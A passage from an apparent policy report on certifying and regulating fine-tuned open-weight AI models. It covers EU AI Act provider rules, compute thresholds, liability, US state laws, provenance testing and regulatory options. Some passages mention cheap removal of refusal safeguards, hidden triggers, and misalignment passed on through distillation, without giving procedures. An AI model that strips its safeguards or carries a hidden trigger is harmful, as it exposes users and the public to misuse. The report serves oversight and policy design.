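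Modification can reduce accuracy. The public fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested lost about 9 points on knowledge and reasoning in both model families, more than they lost on refusing harmful requests. But accuracy on a fixed task is much easier to certify, because the tester knows which inputs to expect and can test the modified version directly.

To test the hospital model that summarises referral letters, an evaluator could run the new version on past letters that mention an allergy and count how often the summary leaves it out. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, if none of about 3,000 summaries left out the allergy, that would show with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below one in 1,000. This result wouldn't depend on how the original model had performed. If the hospital fine-tuned the model again, it could repeat the test on a fresh set of letters, much as under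 an FDA change-control plan.

The experiments on language models suggest two precautions. The evaluator should test the model inside the hospital's own software, with letters in their usual format, because Betley and colleagues found that format affects behaviour. The hospital also needs to trust whoever did the fine-tuning, since a test on ordinary letters could miss a hidden trigger.

Passing a similar test of refusals would be much weaker evidence of safety, because people who want to misuse a model choose their own requests and can change the model after the test.

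The hospital can also put some protection outside the model, as comma.ai does with the panda. A separate program could compare each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record and hold back any that didn't match. Fine-tuning the model wouldn't weaken that program, but the program would protect only the hospital's patients, because anyone else with the weights could run the model without it.

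## Who the law holds responsible for a modified model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a person who changes a high-risk AI system often takes over the original maker's duties. But a person who fine-tunes and publishes a general-purpose model usually takes on no new duties, because the European Commission judges changes to those models mainly by how much computation they used. American state laws on advanced AI are also based on computation, and they mostly don't cover small modifiers. Very few of these rules require anyone to check a modified model before its release.

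### When a modifier becomes the provider

The AI Act places most duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider's role is similar to an approval holder's. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs outside assessment. Systems meant for uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification or screening job applicants, are also generally high-risk.

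*Article 25*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, makes somebody other than the original maker the provider if they:

- put their own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk
- change the purpose of some other system so that it becomes high-risk

If a recruitment agency adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, a use the chatbot's developer never intended, the agency becomes the provider, even if it doesn't change any of the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and builds a new system around it is that system's provider from the start because they developed it, so Article 25 may not be needed to give them that role.

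Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a modification is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or change the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

This legal test depends on a change's effect rather than its size, so fine-tuning on 100 examples could count. That fits the experiments, in which small amounts of training sometimes had large effects. But they also suggest that a modifier often has to repeat the tests to tell whether compliance has suffered.

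*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, has a looser test. It treats a system as new whenever a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance. Under that wording, almost any fine-tuning of a high-risk system would make it a new system. A recital can guide a court but can't override an article, so the point remains open. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in development in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

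### Assessment, and changes planned in advance

A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires this even if the modifier keeps the system for its own use.

Systems that continue to learn after release are an exception. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider set them out at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change-control plan.

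The definition in Article 3 may exclude more changes, because it leaves out any change the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system keeps learning. The maker of a hospital triage tool could perhaps plan for each hospital to tune the tool on its own records, and specify the data and the tests. A hospital that followed the plan might then need no new assessment. An outsider can't normally use another company's FDA plan in this way. But the definition in Article 3 would not help a modifier whose change the original maker hadn't thought of or didn't want, because the maker would have to write the plan.

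For every listed use except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so most systems will get less outside scrutiny than the word "assessment" suggests. The recruitment agency, for example, would check and certify its own ranking tool.

Providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the official European standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have approved to carry out assessments. The European standards are late, so more providers may need a notified body than lawmakers expected.

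### What the original developer still owes

Once a modifier becomes the provider, the original developer is no longer the provider of that system but must still cooperate. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has required the developer to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine developers that refuse.

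Makers of aftermarket car parts, who often have to discover such weaknesses for themselves, would like to have the same right.

However, a developer can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in a licence might be enough. That sentence would not help a developer whose system was already high-risk, since the modifier would not be changing it into one.

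Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or component for it. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The requirement seems hard to apply to a developer who posts weights for anyone to download, because the developer may never learn who has used them.

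Open-source AI systems have a broader exemption under Article 2 of the Act, but it ends when someone puts the system on the market or into service as a high-risk system. Article 3 defines putting a system on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so a hobbyist who shares a modified system with no business behind it may still fall outside the provider rules. The American make-inoperative rule has a similar gap for private car owners.

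### Cars and medical devices

Only a few provisions of the AI Act, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council, apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain laws, including the European law on vehicle type approval. Article 25 is not among those provisions, so a person who publishes a fork for European cars does not become its provider under the AI Act. Type approval still governs the car, and UN Regulation 156 gives outsiders no right to add their software to an approved vehicle.

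Lawmakers expect the separate product laws to eventually include requirements matching the AI Act's. The amendments also moved industrial machinery into this group and let member states allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in all these products.

Medical devices are in the other group, where the AI Act's requirements apply as part of the assessment that device law already demands. If the device needs a notified body, that body checks the AI requirements too. Under European device law, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or alters it in a way that may affect compliance, also takes on the manufacturer's obligations. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law and similar laws already protect people equally well, so that it can drop the duplicate AI requirements.

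Whether the hospital's letter summariser falls under these rules depends on what the hospital intends it to do. If device law doesn't treat it as a device that needs outside assessment, it isn't high-risk on this ground. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A summary that omits an allergy could endanger health, so the hospital couldn't rely on this exception by calling the summariser a time-saver.

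### Rules that don't apply yet

None of the high-risk duties described so far was in force in December 2026. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then, and further copies of the same model, are exempt from the rules until somebody significantly changes their design. The exemption protects companies from having to reassess old products all at once, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. If a developer redesigned an old system to fix a weakness, the improved version could need a full assessment that the original did not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if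 their design has not changed.

### General-purpose models and the one-third line

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025. A provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

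The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

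For many language models, the number of operations used in training is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The table applies this to a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
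| Line if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure | about 0.7 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 0.0001 trillion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning used 50,000 times less computation than the one-third threshold. It also used about 7,000 times less than the fallback threshold, a fixed amount for people who don't know how much computation the original model took.

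The Commission uses computation as its measure because a developer can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. The threshold is relative to the original model's computation, which treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model. The Commission also expects a change above the threshold to involve enough new data to make the copyright and training-data duties worthwhile. It thinks the original provider of an advanced model could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks.

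These are good reasons to expect a big change above the line, but the experiments show that changes below it are often big too. The attack that partly restored dangerous biological knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.1% as much data as the original training, putting it more than 300 times below the line. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Compressing a model by quantisation uses almost no training computation, so it could hardly ever cross the line.

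The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" and accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It may change its approach and is looking into other measures, possibly including benchmarks. Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could in principle decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk by removing its safeguards. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically" when they cross the threshold, so those who make small changes have little reason to expect such a decision.

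A strict rule would also have drawbacks. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, many of them small adaptations by people with no legal staff. If they all had to write technical documentation and a copyright policy, many would probably stop publishing or ignore the law, and most of the paperwork would have nothing to do with safety.

It isn't always clear who counts as the modifier. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a company's online service, the company keeps the weights. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, so the company might count as the modifier.

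### What happens above the line

A modifier who crosses the threshold has fairly light duties if the original is an ordinary general-purpose model. The documentation only has to cover the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the new data.

If the model is open-source, the modifier may not need to write the technical documentation. This exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, the weights are public, and access is free. Licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to seek separate permission do not qualify, but a licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. The modifier still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

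The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold about 14 times the example model's total. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model with adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A modifier who becomes a provider by changing such a model takes on all these duties, and the open-source exemption no longer applies.

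Even then, the model needs no approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a recall and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers resemble NHTSA's, and recalling published weights would be as hard as recalling a fork.

### A ban that looks at safeguards

One new European rule depends on what a modified system will produce. Since 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments have banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

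A supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce the banned material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it "without requiring significant technical modification". A company that fine-tuned an image model to make banned images and put it on the market would therefore break the law, however little computation it used. The original developer probably would not, as long as its own safeguards were reasonable and removing them took significant technical work.

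That last condition may be hard to apply to open-weight models, because a court would have to decide whether removing refusal training, which is cheap and well documented, is still a "significant" modification. Under the preamble, the corrective measures reasonably expected of a developer after someone bypasses the safeguards depend partly on how it distributes its system, including whether the release is open source.

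### Paying for injuries

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, determines who compensates people injured by a defective product. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove the defect, the harm and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

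Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

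The European Commission's one-third threshold does not protect companies from liability claims, because the guidelines that set it apply only to the AI Act. A company could fine-tune a medical model on a few thousand examples, have no duties as a model provider, and still have to compensate a patient injured by the modified product.

A modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. Someone who fitted a new exhaust to a car can easily show this if the defect is in the brakes. It is harder to show for a fine-tuned model, because training may have changed every weight, leaving no unmodified part to point to. The modifier's best evidence would be that the original model made the same mistake on the same input.

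The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a fork would therefore normally not be liable under it, though national negligence law might still apply. A company that builds the volunteer's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. But if a driver downloads a fork from a volunteer and installs it at home, there may be no company for an injured person to sue.

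### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

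A small modifier falls outside the law even if it starts from a frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computation. That threshold is about 140 times the computation used to train the 8-billion-parameter model.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have kept the original developer responsible for fine-tuned copies of a model unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Critics argued that this would discourage companies from publishing weights, since they could not control what others did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

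New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Its start date is 1 January 2027. Ordinary fine-tuning by a small company would fall far below thresholds of this size.

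Federal product law applies to a modified model based on what it is used for. A company that fine-tunes a model to diagnose disease may need FDA clearance no matter how little computation it used, and NHTSA can investigate defects in software that helps steer a car. The federal government could also challenge the state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal them.

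### Which of these laws certify anything

Most of these laws give somebody duties without requiring an independent finding that the modified system is safe.

| Law | What brings a modifier under it | Who checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most listed uses | A new high-risk purpose or an effect on compliance | The modifier |
| AI Act, biometric systems | The same | The modifier or a notified body |
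| AI Act, medical devices | The same | A notified body, if device law requires one |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Usually, over a third of the original computation | Nobody outside |
| Product Liability Directive | A substantial modification, supplied commercially or put into service | Nobody |
| SB 53 | Using more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody outside |

Only assessment by a notified body is certification in the strict sense. It is something like an aircraft's supplemental type certificate, in that an outsider can take responsibility for a changed system, get technical help from the original developer, and have a recognised body examine the result. But it will not be available under the AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest. It also covers only systems with a stated purpose, so a notified body could not assess an open-weight model that a developer has fine-tuned and posted for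 any use.

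## Which approval methods could work for modified open-weight models

Regulators could certify a modified open-weight model inside a fixed product with much the same methods they use for engine tunes and insulin software. Those methods don't work for a model that anyone may alter and run privately. For such models, regulators can do more by acting on the original release than by trying to approve every change.

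The aircraft parts, engine tunes and insulin software that won approval had five things in common:

- a fixed identity
- a limited interface with everything around them
- a property that a tester could measure
- a named approval holder
- a way to trace and recall the copies in use

### Identity

A model file easily meets the first condition, because a certificate could list the file's cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight.

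However, an AI system's behavior depends on more than its weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also counts changes to a model's instructions, tools and supporting programs as modifications. It cites research in which most of the improvements made after training, some of them of this kind, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A hospital could change what a certified model can do by connecting it to a web browser, without changing the hash of its weights. The certificate would therefore have to list the instructions, tools and settings as well as the weights.

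Hashes also can't help find disguised copies, because someone can reorder a model's weights to change the file's hash without changing the model's answers.

### Interface, tests and responsibility

Whoever controls the computer a model runs on determines whether its interface is limited. The maker of a medical product can control the inputs and measure a specific property, such as how often the model misses allergies. But nobody can list all the conditions under which people will use weights that anyone can download.

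A company that sells a product can also be its approval holder. Those who fine-tune models range from multinational companies to individuals working alone, and many could not take on that role. Williams and colleagues add that even a willing modifier may know too little about the original model to spot a new risk, while the original developer can't foresee every modification. An approval holder would therefore need documents and test access from the original developer, which the EU's AI Act will require in some cases.

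### Reaching every copy

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it is to fix a learned system even when one company controls every copy. Its taxis sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove past it.

Waymo updated every affected car, but most of the incidents happened after the update, Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

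*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, so a later update may have solved the problem, and NHTSA has not yet made a finding. But a regulator can't assume that a fault is gone just because every car has the new software.

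The developer of an open-weight model is in a much weaker position than Waymo. It can publish corrected weights, but it can't make anyone download them. A fix that works on the original model may also fail on modified versions of it. The safety patch that Han and Takahashi tested, for example, worked better on Llama models than on Qwen models.

American politicians have raised the same concern about Chinese models. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products that don't disclose its origin. They compare this with the equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

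In their foreword to the report, the chairmen write that replacing a model's derivatives "can take months of work". Some coverage, including *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), says that removing the models would take several years, but the chairmen use "years" for foreign technology such as Huawei's. They want to restrict Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. But even months is a long time to leave a dangerous fault in a product, and the work can't start until somebody finds the copies.

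### Tracing a model's ancestry

A regulator that learned of a dangerous flaw in a popular model would want to find the models made from it. Their makers may have changed the name or left the original model out of the description, so researchers have developed tests that look for similarities that suggest two models are related.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs only the ability to send a model questions:

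1. The tester writes a set of random, unpredictable prompts.
2. The suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated models each predict the next token.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspect agrees with each of the others.
4. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, the tester concludes that they are related.

If the suspect model matches the possible parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and matches no unrelated model on more than 40%, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

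On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90% of the true parent-and-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it identified were correct. But the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. The test can also miss heavily retrained models, and it isn't designed to catch someone who deliberately hides a model's origin.

Tests that examine a model's internals can do better, but some do much worse. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such tests on 56 models from seven families.

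| Method | What it compares | Related pairs it recognised | Unrelated pairs it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal activity on chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Which parts of a text the model attends to | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How much each stage of processing changes the internal activity | 100% | 100% |

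PCS can't compare certain compressed copies, so its figures leave out seven models. REEF classified every pair as related, apparently because models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity. A regulator that relied on REEF would wrongly accuse developers whose models are unrelated.

TrFP made no mistakes, but Tang and colleagues invented it, chose the test models and tested only 672 unrelated pairs. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, the true rate of false matches could be about 0.4%. At that rate, a regulator comparing one flawed model with a million unrelated models on a public site would get more than 4,000 false matches. The test is better suited to checking a short list of suspected matches.

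Other methods help in particular cases. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to identify several parent models at once, which is useful for merged models. The method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares weights, and one version is meant to work even when someone has disguised a model's origin. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) need information about the original training data, which a developer may not want to disclose.

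All of these methods can help confirm a suspicion about a model that a regulator can access. They can't find a copy on a private computer, and they don't show whether a descendant inherited the flaw, which the regulator would still have to test for.

### A model inside a medical product

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise referral letters and sells it to hospitals as a medical device. The company can control and test the model, keep a list of customers, and send each one an update. This is close to what Tidepool did with Loop. A change-control plan could cover later retraining.

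The tests could still miss a hidden trigger or a rare error, but medical regulators already accept some uncertainty of this kind.

### Alpamayo

Alpamayo is a family of open-weight driving models that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in January for developers to fine-tune, test and distil into smaller models (NVIDIA, 2026). In August, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super for commercial use, according to Mitchell (2026).

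The whole model family now has a permissive licence, OpenMDW-1.1, which lets anyone retrain the models and sell the results. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists more than 600,000 downloads by August, though this figure doesn't show how many cars use the models.

Alpamayo 2 Super is about three times the size of the earlier 10-billion-parameter models, and NVIDIA intends it for data centres. Developers can use it to label driving footage and to train smaller models that go into cars. A regulator would therefore certify a carmaker's smaller model in a particular car, not Alpamayo itself.

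Certifying a driving model is more manageable than certifying a chatbot. A driving model takes in camera images and plans a path, and separate code could check the path against fixed limits, as the panda checks openpilot's commands. The carmaker could hold the approval and update its cars. But the regulator would still need driving tests for rare situations, such as a stopped police car on a motorway.

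According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Super ranks first on LingoQA, a test of reasoning about driving, but answering questions well is weak evidence that a car will brake in time. The model also writes an explanation of each decision, which NVIDIA says makes validation easier. But the explanation is another output of the model, so a tester would have to check that it matches what determines the car's path.

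Tracing flaws is harder. If Alpamayo has a flaw, several carmakers' models might learn it through distillation. In experiments on language models, one model could pass on misalignment to another through training data that looked harmless. Carmakers don't need NVIDIA's permission to use a distilled model, so NVIDIA may not know whom to warn. A regulator could solve much of this problem by requiring each carmaker to record which models it used in training.

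A driver who retrained one of these models at home and installed it in a car would not have the carmaker's test records or its ability to issue a recall. The regulator would face much the same problems as with an openpilot fork.

### A general model that anyone can alter

The hardest case is a general language model that people download, change and run on their own computers. A regulator could identify and test one version, but the next user could alter it the same day. Safeguards would offer little protection. The House chairmen write that removing them from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

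| Condition | Medical product | Retrained driving model in a carmaker's cars | General model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed identity | Yes, if the certificate also covers instructions and tools | Yes, for each release | Only for one file at a time |
| Limited interface | Yes | Partly, because roads vary so much | No |
| Testable property | Yes | Yes, but rare failures need many tests | Only an estimate of the worst case |
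| Named approval holder | The product's maker | The carmaker | Often nobody |
| Tracing and recall | Yes, through customer records | Yes for the cars, but not for other copies | No |

Regulators have six main options, and the best choice depends on which of these cases they are dealing with.

### Ban some uses

According to Smalley, the House chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. That ban would depend on a model's origin, but a regulator could similarly ban modified models from medical devices or cars unless they are certified.

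A ban would deprive American companies of useful models. The chairmen themselves found that these companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. People could also easily evade a ban by renaming a model, and the diesel pickups show that many people ignore a ban when they gain enough from the modification.

These problems are smaller if the ban covers only particular products. A hospital or government contractor keeps records, can demand them from its suppliers and has a lot to lose if it breaks the law. A ban on owning modified weights would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to search private computers.

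### Approve an envelope

A regulator could approve the limits around a model and let developers change the model itself. Comma.ai makes this case for openpilot. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that a modifier could deal with a risk by confining the model to a restricted environment.

Approving the envelope saves work because one approval can cover many versions of the model. But an envelope can stop only the failures it can detect. A program that compares summaries with a patient's allergy list would catch a missing allergy but not a wrong diagnosis. The regulator could therefore approve the envelope only for the failures it has been shown to catch, and require tests of the model for the rest.

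An envelope is no use for a general model on a private computer, because the user can delete it.

### Approve each version

Williams and colleagues compare modified models with medicines. The maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original. In the EU and UK, a company can make a minor change to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but it needs permission for a major one. Williams and colleagues suggest that if models needed approval before release, major modifications might need it too.

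The rule would require an enormous amount of work if it covered every model. Hugging Face had 1.86 million models when Laufer and colleagues studied it. If each model took one assessor a day, 1,000 assessors working 220 days a year would need more than eight years to assess them all, and developers would publish many more in the meantime.

Only a small share of those models are likely to end up in medical devices or cars, so approving each version of a safety-critical product is much more realistic. The bigger problem is deciding which changes are minor, since a small amount of fine-tuning can have broad effects. A regulator could avoid that decision by requiring the same automated tests after every change and saving expert review for versions with unexpected results.

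### Register modifications and report problems

Through registration, regulators would learn which models people have modified and who is responsible for them. Williams and colleagues sketch a system that would apply only to people who modify a model the law already regulates. It would cover them if they purposely or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or if there were other reasons to think their changes had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large amount of computation.

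The modifier would have to register the model, the changes and the intended use. The modifier would then have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken effective measures to reduce the risk. The original developer could spare modifiers this work by showing that the model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

The proposal keeps the burden on hobbyists fairly small, but a developer who never retests a modified model could weaken its safeguards without knowing it. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can do this by accident. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a short safety test after any modification to a covered model.

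American proposals from 2026 focus on disclosure. The House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI components in a product. The Trump administration has considered making companies say on their websites if they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Its notice might not include the version of Qwen or Airbnb's changes to it, so it would be of limited use in a recall.

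European food law offers a better approach. It requires food businesses to be able to identify who supplied a product and which businesses it went to next, so officials can trace contamination in both directions. AI companies could keep similar records of the models they receive and supply.

Registration records would help regulators find the honest companies that need to fix a flaw, even though criminals won't register. Failing to register could also be an offence, which prosecutors could prove without showing that the model had hurt anyone.

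### Rely on liability

Governments could leave modifications alone and let courts award compensation for any harm that results. Williams and colleagues note that this avoids burdening developers over risks that never materialise and can cover dangers nobody foresaw. They also found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete harm, which is an argument against imposing heavy rules too early. But they point out that it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused an injury, so the small number of cases may partly reflect a lack of evidence.

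The same difficulty makes liability unreliable. An injured person may have to prove that the developer was careless while the developer holds most of the information. Lawmakers can help by letting courts presume a defect or responsibility in some cases, as the EU's new directive does. But compensation can't undo a death, and a presumption won't help a victim if the modifier is anonymous or has no money.

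### Act on the original release

Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary. They recommend requiring developers to consider how others might modify a model, identify which changes would create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where they can. They would add new duties for modifiers only if monitoring showed that enough harm was still occurring.

The original developer of a closed model can screen customers, monitor fine-tuning and cut off people who break the rules. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are impractical for open models. The developer's most important decisions therefore come before release: what to leave out of the training data, how to test the worst case and whether to publish the weights.

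This option puts most of the cost on relatively few well-funded companies. It is also the only option that can affect every later copy of a general model, including copies on private computers. But a developer can't predict every modification, as OpenAI's researchers admitted about their own worst-case tests. To allow for this, a regulator could require a safety margin and fail any model that came close to a dangerous level of ability.

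Foreign developers are a harder problem. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. An American rule about releases would not have stopped Zhipu. The United States could keep Zhipu's model out of its hospitals and government systems, but keeping it from criminals would require agreements with other countries.

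### Competition and outside inspection

Supporters of open models argue that approval rules favour large firms. Williams and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. Open models can also help competition, which is one of NVIDIA's arguments for publishing Alpamayo. However, NVIDIA is itself a very large company and benefits when more developers train models on its chips.

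Tidepool, a nonprofit, won approval, but the process took years and it needed another company's help to reach patients. Regulators could reduce the burden by publishing standard tests, paying for small developers to run them, and accepting evidence that several developers gathered together. Approval still would not be free, and some useful modifications would probably never reach the market.

The other argument is that requiring approval would reduce outside inspection. This is a serious concern, because much of the evidence about weak safeguards comes from researchers who downloaded open-weight models and altered them without asking permission. If Hossain and colleagues had needed approval for each modified version, they could hardly have tested so many.

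A regulator can avoid most of this problem by requiring approval only when someone sells or deploys a safety-critical product. Researchers could then keep modifying models in their laboratories. But the objection is stronger against limits on the original release, because outsiders can't fully inspect weights that a developer never publishes. The developer could give selected researchers access, but fewer people could examine the model than if it were public, and the developer might choose the researchers least likely to embarrass it.
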